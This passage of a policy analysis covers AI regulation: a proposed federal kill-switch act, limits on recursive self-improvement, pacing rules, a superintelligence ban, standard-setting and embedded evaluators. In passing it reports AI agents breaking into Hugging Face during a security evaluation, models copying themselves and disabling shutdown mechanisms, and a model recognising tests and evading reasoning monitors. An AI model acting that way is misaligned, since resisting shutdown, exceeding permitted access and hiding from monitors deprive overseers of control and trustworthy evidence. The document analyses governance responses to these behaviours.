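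California has not yet turned this into a bill, but Congress has a detailed one. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House in July, the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off users' access to it.

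The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of the following, outside structured testing:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
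- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary's order must be proportionate. The bill suggests a scale of responses for companies to prepare, from slowing a model down or disabling one capability to moving customers onto an earlier version. These options matter because hospitals and utilities may depend on the model. A company that receives an order must save the model's weights and logs, warn its users and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then check this by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

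The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company covered would owe a full year's AI revenue after 25 days.

The bill defines an incident so broadly that the Secretary could find grounds to act against almost any developer, because any intention a model hides from a monitor counts, however trivial. Yet officials could act only after an incident had occurred, even if they had convincing evidence that an attack was about to happen. The exception for testing may even exclude the event that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a security evaluation. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a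 controlled environment, so a court might hold that the exception ends when agents escape. Drafters could settle this by stating in the bill that the exception ends at that point.

A law that allows action before an incident needs a standard of proof, and the standard can rise with the length of the shutdown. Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million a day and a feared attack would cause $10 billion of harm. A one-day shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 0.5 percentage points. A 30-day shutdown costs $1.5 billion, so it would have to lower the chance by at least 15 points. Officials could therefore order a short shutdown on fairly weak evidence, but should have to give a court much stronger evidence to extend it.

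Commerce's June order barred only foreign nationals, but every customer lost access because Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other customers. Graduated responses will help only if developers have already built the means to carry out each step, which is a reason to require drills.

Critics doubt that a shutdown switch would work on the models that most need one. Semafor reports that models have tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. A developer can still stop a model by cutting the power to its own servers, if the model can't reach the controls and no copy has escaped. The verified shutdown protocols that California recommends should therefore include a test in which the model tries to resist. No protocol can shut down a model once other people have downloaded its weights, and the federal bill seems to leave out companies that publish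 weights but don't run the model for customers.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the political objection that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the decision and both serve the same president. Making any order expire after a few days unless a judge approves it would be a stronger safeguard than consultation.

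### Caps on recursive self-improvement

California's governor says the state's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is aimed at a model that can design its own successor "without human input". The concern is that each generation of AI would build the next faster than people could check it.

The phrase "without human input" would be a poor legal test, because a company could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve the final design. If legislators counted any help from AI, the cap would cover ordinary programming tools. Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improved a training pipeline would count, or an agent that ran the experiments and picked the best results. He distinguishes a single improvement from a change to the process that produces further improvements. The distinction is useful, but a better training pipeline fits both categories.

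A drafter can avoid part of the problem by regulating what officials can observe. Lorica finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor, though he doubts that a developer's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to keep a model in public use for three to nine months before the company's own researchers may use it. Public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a company's training systems.

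Another approach is to require companies to give notice before they expand a model's capabilities. Under a proposed California ballot measure described by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, companies would notify a new state commission, which could delay an expansion in limited circumstances. This would shift attention from how a company made a model to how much more the model can do, although "capability expansion" also needs a definition.

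The recommendations call for both a cap on automated AI research and transparency about it. Reports on how much research is done by AI agents, and how often people overrule them, would give officials a basis for setting the cap. Until officials have that information, a power to pause a particular project would be easier to defend than a general limit.

A state cap is also limited by geography. The ballot measure's text, published by the California Attorney General, covers research in California and systems offered to Californian users. A developer could move its automated research to another state and face the rules only when it offered the resulting model in California, after the self-improvement had happened.

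### Limits on the pace of development

Some proposals would slow the whole frontier instead of stopping one model or project. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, listed four options for the United States. A government could:

- pause work on more capable models and devote all computing power to customers;
- set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else;
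- make developers use older models for AI research, for example ones that are nine months behind;
- cap the risk that each company may create, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Even the last option allows a lot of risk. Three companies that each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing one within a year.

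According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested on 30 November that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. A score of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

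Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a developer whose model had reached the perplexity limit could keep making it more capable. A law that used perplexity would also need tests of what models can do, and an agency that could change the measure once companies learned to game it.

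#### A model of six rules

The economist Li Gan tested rules of this kind in a mathematical model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, while computing power doubles every six months. A developer divides that power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control, and its chance at any moment depends on:

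monthly hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which makes every later AI system safer. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In this mathematical model, slowing development does not make each advance less dangerous, and it exposes people to the current system for longer. Delay therefore helps mainly if safety researchers use the time well.

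Gan compares six rules. Four come from the AI Futures Project's list, and the other two move computing power into safety research. The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with developing at full speed. The ranges cover ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | Result |
|---|---|---|
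| Minimum shares for customers and safety | How the developer classifies its computing, and its published safety research | 15 to 71 points lower; 5 points higher in the main scenario if safety research achieves nothing |
| Pause with all computing for customers | That no computing trains or improves models | Safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed, so a late pause can raise the risk |
| Pause with freed computing used for safety | That capability research stops and safety computing does safety work | 21 to 68 points lower |
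| Older models for research | Which model the researchers use | From 36 points lower to 12 higher |
| Minimum safety share taken from customers | How the developer classifies its computing, and its published safety research | No delay; no change in risk if safety research achieves nothing |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | From 74 points lower to 24 higher |

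Rules that fix how a developer uses its computing power also fix how long development takes, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research is. Under a risk ceiling, the remaining risk is fixed and the length of development depends on that productivity. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the ceiling delays development by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52. OpenAI's proposal resembles a ceiling because developers would wait at each limit for as long as it took to build adequate safeguards.

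Governments may not be willing to wait that long. Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a delay of at most 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. In his main scenario, without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even if they used all the computing power. They have 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can guarantee both limits.

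Gan's best-performing plan starts with a 12-month learning period, in which the developer uses all its computing power for safety research and does no work on capability. By the end of that period it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan meets both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and get no services until development finishes in month 30. If regulators can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a 7.5-month learning period is enough and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%.

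Gan derives these figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements and does not present them as estimates. Surveys of AI researchers put the danger far lower, with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk would not change the productivity levels, because Gan scales the ceiling down with it. The results depend more on the assumption that early safety knowledge protects much stronger models. If half of that knowledge loses its value as models get stronger, the learning-first plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. The model also assumes that developers obey and that assessors can measure monthly risk, which nobody can yet do.

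The result on timing is the most useful for drafting a law. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, but a pause that begins near the end adds exposure to a dangerous model and leaves little remaining development for new knowledge to make safer. A legislature that waited for clear signs of trouble before writing a pacing law would probably be too late to benefit from it.

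### Prohibition

The most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently outlaw developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. It would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, to deal with foreign competition (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

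The argument for a ban is that no later remedy would work. If a system could permanently disempower humanity, officials could not correct a mistaken approval, and an order to shut the system down might fail.

The scope of a ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it in two ways. The first covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

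The second definition is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best human minds. It requires only that a system match human performance, and it is unclear from the summary whether that means an average adult or a leading expert. Current models already match an average adult on many written tasks. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, made this criticism in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits. A court might read the ban narrowly because of its title, but a developer facing penalties could not rely on that.

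Drafters could narrow the ban to systems that outperform leading experts across a specified set of fields. This would exempt today's models, but a developer cannot test a system until it has built it, and by then the ban has failed. A ban on development therefore needs a trigger that officials can check before or during training, such as the planned amount of computation or the results of tests at fixed points.

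The temporary pause has a different flaw. It ends only when the regulator is running and has written its rules, so it could last for years if Congress were slow to fund the new department or confirm its head. The EU, for example, appointed its scientific panel on AI about ten months late. An expiry date that Congress could extend by a vote would make legislators answer for each extension.

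## Turning duties into technical standards

Two developers can obey the same duty to assess catastrophic risk and learn very different things. One might ask its model 200 multiple-choice questions about viruses, while the other hires 300 people to attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. A technical standard can establish which of these assessments is good enough. It has to specify the test, the result that calls for a precaution, and how much uncertainty in that result is tolerable.

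The uncertainty is easy to overlook. In the earlier example, a developer promises to hold back any model that doubles untrained people's success rate. Suppose it gives the model to 50 people and compares them with 50 who work without it. Ten succeed in the first group and five in the second, so the measured rate has doubled. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.7 to 5.4. The model might slightly reduce success, or it might multiply it fivefold. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 1.6 and 2.5.

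The decision then depends on which end of the interval matters. If a developer must hold a model back only when the whole interval is above 1, it can release this model after the small trial but not after the large one. If it may release a model only when the whole interval is below 2, it could not use the small trial to justify releasing even a model that made no measured difference, because with five successes in each group the interval still reaches 3.2. Releasing such a model under this rule would require a trial with about 144 people in each group. The choice between these rules can't be settled by statistics, because it is about who bears the risk when the evidence is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the cautious course and added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices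 develop biological weapons.

### How a standard gains legal force

A legislature can make a standard compulsory by referring to it in a law. American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. If the law names a particular edition, it becomes outdated when a new one comes out, and the legislature has to amend it. If the law adopts whatever edition is newest, a private body can change the law, and some state courts have refused to allow that. A public agency that adopts each new edition by regulation avoids both problems, provided it has the staff to keep up.

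The EU instead presumes that a company complies with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's *Official Journal*. As the European Commission explains, public authorities then have to disprove compliance. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method meets the law's requirements. This suits a young field because companies can lawfully use a better test even if the standard doesn't include it.

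A law can also protect companies from liability if they follow a standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies sued over data breaches a defence if their security programmes reasonably followed a recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised AI risk framework and found and fixed their own violation. These defences cost the state little because no regulator has to inspect anyone. But if the standard is weak, a developer could run an inadequate test, release a dangerous model and still have a defence against the people it harms. Treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim can rebut, is safer than granting immunity.

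California's SB 53 uses none of these methods. But it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a standard that a developer promises to follow in its framework is binding until the developer changes the framework.

### The European route

Harmonised standards for the AI Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. The procedure has four steps:

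1. The Commission sends a request that lists the subjects and sets a deadline.
2. A joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings but do not draft.
3. The national bodies put each draft out for public comment, called an enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote before CEN and CENELEC publish it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and lists it in the *Official Journal*. The presumption applies only from then on.

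The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, while legislators were still changing the text that the standards had to match. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one based on the final Act. It asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks to finish. Two months earlier, they had told Euronews that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025).

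| Planned date | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | All the standards, under the first request | Missed |
| 31 August 2025 | All the standards, under the second request | Missed |
| End of 2026 | The key standards, under an emergency plan | One listed in October 2026; the rest still in development that month |
| 2 August 2026 | Most duties on high-risk systems apply | Legislators moved them to December 2027 and August 2028 |

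There were several causes. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AI standards group AIQI Consortium, lists the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the search for consensus in a very large committee (Smith, in *What happened*). International standards also lacked some of what the Act requires. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024) records that JTC 21 declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with the international bodies because of "the specificities of the European context". Many of the experts who joined the committee had never drafted a standard, according to a committee presentation circulated by the Council of the European Union (*Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025).

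In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in its enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the standard's next version. This saves months, but the standard is published with known faults uncorrected.

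The first standard to get through all four steps covers quality management, meaning a company's internal procedures for complying with the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026, almost 41 months after the first request. The risk management standard is further behind. Work on it began in April 2024, and Germany's enquiry ran until 11 November 2026 (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The quality standard took about a year from enquiry to listing, and at that pace the risk standard would be listed only a few months before companies need it in December 2027. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several standards are now expected only by April 2027. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires in February 2027.

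The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Companies could legally have complied without the standards by using their own methods, but legislators decided that this would cost too much. The standards bodies, which are private associations and faced no penalty for missing a deadline, therefore helped delay the duties by more than a year.

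A drafter can reduce this risk with a fallback. The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards do not arrive, but the 2026 amendments list these specifications among the items that were late. A fallback needs its own deadline, and staff who start work before the main route has failed.

All ten subjects concern high-risk systems such as hiring tools. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. If it requested them in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for quality management, the first standard would take effect in mid-2030.

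### The code of practice as a substitute

The EU has relied on its code of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office began organising the work in July 2024, and the code was ready in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but a small group of independent chairs and vice-chairs decided what went in. They took a year, compared with more than three for JTC 21, largely because they did not need a consensus or a vote of national bodies.

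The code has less legal force in return. The 2026 amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" because following one creates no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof does not shift to the AI Office.

The code also leaves much to interpret. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026) examines a single commitment from the code's safety and security chapter, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Under the code, providers assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that this management works. The study analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and produces a checklist. A commitment to measure a model's ability to help build a weapon will need even more explanation than this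 one about job responsibilities.

### American and international standards

In the United States, the main author of AI guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, tells organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with chemical and biological weapons among those risks. Neither document sets a score at which a developer should stop.

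The framework remains voluntary, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which compares eight jurisdictions. They point out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty for a company that ignores it.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models. It has also compared Chinese models with American ones, and Prabhakar and colleagues cite its work for an estimate that the best Chinese systems trail by three to eight months. Such tests can show which of two models is more capable, but not how capable is too dangerous. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the institute left developers to decide how much risk of misuse to accept.

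The best-known international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers who is responsible for AI in an organisation, how staff assess risks and how managers review the results. A certificate shows that a company has a management system for AI, but not that anyone tested a particular model. Two certified developers could set very different limits for the same danger. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the AI Act's, so it asked for a new standard.

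According to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, the international committee had published 44 AI standards by July 2026 and had 48 in development. Most of the published standards deal with vocabulary, data quality, bias and management. Those in development included a series on testing AI and guidance on the risks of generative systems. Frontier developers still have no agreed standard for which dangerous abilities to test, how hard to try to bring them out, or what result should stop a release.

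### What tests cannot yet show

More money and a faster committee would not completely solve the problem, because tests become outdated. In 2020, researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the best version of GPT-3 scored about 44%. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023, two and a half years later. At that level, an exam can no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and its questions may have leaked into training data. MMLU measures knowledge rather than danger, but a hazard test can become outdated in the same way. If a committee took 41 months, the test it prescribed could be obsolete by the time it finished.

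A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counts of how often models recognise tests are probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

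A good test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a developer runs a model through 300 realistic tasks and sees no dangerous act. If the tasks are independent and typical of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Now suppose the model recognised 240 of the tasks as tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 60 tasks show how it ordinarily behaves, so the limit rises to about 5%. The developer could make this correction only if it knew which tasks the model had recognised.

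A standard can still require good testing practice, even though a pass doesn't prove that a model is safe. It could require developers to report how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, and to discount the results accordingly. It could set a minimum effort for bringing out dangerous abilities, such as a certain number of attempts with the tools and reasoning time that a determined attacker would have. It could also require developers to keep some tests secret, compare test results with the model's behaviour in real use, and publish the margin of error.

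Each prescribed test should have an expiry date. A full committee could set the parts of a standard that change slowly, such as how to design a trial and report its uncertainty, while a public testing body updates the list of tests every few months. When results are too uncertain to support a release decision, the standard should direct the developer to take precautions that do not depend on the model behaving well, such as isolating it from the internet during tests.

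### Who writes the standards

Companies have strong reasons to take part in this work, because a clause about testing can delay them by months or protect them from a lawsuit. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the European committees are heavily skewed towards the technology industry. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports the group's finding that, of 143 members of JTC 21, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society.

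Seats are an imperfect measure of influence, since national bodies cast the formal votes and the Commission can refuse to list a weak standard. Developers also know better than anyone how their tests fail, and a committee without them would probably write rules that nobody could follow. The secrecy is harder to defend. The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* explains that the complaint was partly that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell whether a company weakened a clause that would have bound it. The Commission had answered a similar question in January 2025 by pointing to the associations' code of conduct, which includes transparency as a principle (European Commission's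 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)).

On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her requests are not binding. Publishing names and minutes would cost little and need not slow the drafting. Access to the texts matters too. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews (2024)). Yet DIN, Germany's standards body, charges at least €173.40 for the draft on risk management.

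Balancing the membership is slower and more expensive. Campaign groups and universities need money to send experts to years of meetings, and the EU already provides some of this through StandICT, which has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts. Adding members can also make consensus slower to reach. Small drafting groups, like the one CEN and CENELEC set up in 2025, favour people who already have seats.

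The most important safeguard is to keep some decisions away from the committee. JTC 21's draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN. The omission is defensible because a private committee has no mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept, but it leaves that decision to the company selling the product. A legislature could set the limit itself or have a regulator set it, and ask the committee only how to measure whether a model exceeds it.

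## Arranging independent checking

A developer can follow a good technical standard and still misreport the result, or stop looking once it has the answer it wanted. Independent checking gives someone outside the company a chance to notice. The checker can assess whether the developer complies with a safety framework or, as the FRONTIER Act would require for very large developers, whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

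Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in AI developers' safety work that the developers then corrected. But those developers had invited the reviewers, and a law must also cover developers that would not invite them. Its drafters need to decide who does the checking, who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker may see and when, what it may publish, and what happens if it finds a problem.

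### From choosing a checker to acting on its findings

Accounting firms, research nonprofits, universities and government testing institutes could all do the checking. Accounting firms know how to gather and document evidence, but they may have few staff who could tell whether a model was hiding an ability. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators understand how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It also asks that they hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has picked METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and the consulting company Accenture.

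Paying the checker is harder to arrange than choosing one. Suppose a checker earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. A harsh report could cost it $50 million in fees, while a lenient one would cost it nothing unless someone exposed it. Banning payment tied to the result would not remove this incentive, because the developer could still hire someone else the next year. A regulator could instead assign checkers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all covered developers. Checkers would then want to please the regulator, which is an improvement unless politicians are pressing the regulator to be lenient. A cheaper compromise would let the developer choose the checker, but fix the contract for several years and require the developer to justify any early dismissal to the regulator.

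Access determines what a checker can find. A checker who can only send questions to a finished model learns little more than a customer would. Checkers can find out whether the company's explanation is true if they can also read the model's raw reasoning, test versions saved during training, and question the engineers. Wider access also makes leaks more likely, which is a reason to do the most sensitive work on the company's premises and equipment.

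In June 2026, Anthropic proposed rules for evaluators' access in a framework for legislation, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Evaluators would receive the unredacted risk report, the company's most capable models and "reasonable" answers to relevant questions. A company could use the word "reasonable" to refuse an awkward request, so a statute should send disputes about access to a regulator who can settle them in days.

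When external evaluators test a model matters as much as what they can access. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on both the model and the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo hopes to do such testing itself, so it would benefit if lawmakers agreed, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

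Continuous checking costs more, and inspectors who share an office with engineers for a year may come to see problems as the engineers do. A law could reduce that risk by requiring inspectors to rotate.

Anthropic's framework would give evaluators fairly wide freedom to report their findings. They would publish a review assessing whether the company's evidence was adequate and its redactions appropriate, and stating where they disagree with its conclusions. They would have to keep secrets such as a model's design, cost and size, but could otherwise criticise the company's conduct. The proposal would be stronger if a regulator also received the full text, because the company could then withhold details from its rivals but not from the people who enforce the law.

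Some consequence has to follow a bad finding, or the company can ignore the report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI regulated like aviation, with officials able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Milder consequences include a deadline for repairs and a second test. An official should impose any consequence. If a checker's report blocked a release automatically, a private firm would have a power that the developer could not challenge through the usual appeals.

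### California's two laws of September 2026

Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that mainly concern who may audit AI. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, has the state designate independent verification organisations, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. The details below come from the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

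| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must do | Publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation | Run a register, take complaints about auditors and publish information about them |
| Main rule on independence | The agency must consider whether the organisation is free of the client's control; payment cannot depend on the result | No audit if the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
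| Deadline in the statute | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Deadline in Newsom's executive order | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
| Must developers hire a checker? | No | No |

The Government Operations Agency has to carry out both laws. On 18 September, the Governor of California ordered it to finish the work on SB 813 eight months early and have the register running 13 months early. The order does not change anyone else's obligations, so the ban on selling or conducting audits without registering still starts on 1 January 2029. Unregistered auditors can therefore work lawfully for more than a year after the register opens.

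The early deadlines also depend on staff and money. In August 2025, the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Auditors' fees will go into a dedicated fund, but the agency can spend that money only when the legislature appropriates it.

The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for systems that substantially exceeded it. Verification organisations would have been the auditors qualified to judge the higher level. Legislators removed the commission and both levels, so the state will now certify verification organisations without defining a safe model. The agency must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria and convene working groups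 that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The enacted law barely addresses the later choices. It gives a verification organisation no right to see a model and does not specify the stage at which checking should happen. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation, but the report covers its own methods, governance and funding. SB 813 does not require it to publish its findings about any developer, and a bad finding has no automatic consequence. An article on the *In The News* page of Senator Jerry McNerney's office accurately describes the two laws as infrastructure for a voluntary system.

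The November 2026 proposal would make that system compulsory by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, but it does not specify who would choose and pay the checkers. In the September order that led to it, Newsom also asked whether designated organisations should verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports, risk assessments and kill switches.

Legislators who take up the proposal in January 2027 will also have a timing problem. No organisation can apply for designation until the agency has said what an application must contain, and the agency has until May to do so. If the mandate began before then, companies would have to hire organisations that did not yet exist. Illinois has allowed more time, with compulsory audits starting in January 2028.

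### Checkers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading developers have meanwhile made their own arrangements. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House accord, in which developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

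Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto what they publish.

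OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewards models for secretly working against their developers, whether hard testing brings out such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
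- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

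These tasks are useful but amount to less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask to see more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with wider access in early 2027.

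| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to each assessor's agreed task |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

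The exception for internal models is serious. If Transluce found an unreleased model behaving like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it could not tell the public. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. That is better than reporting only to managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

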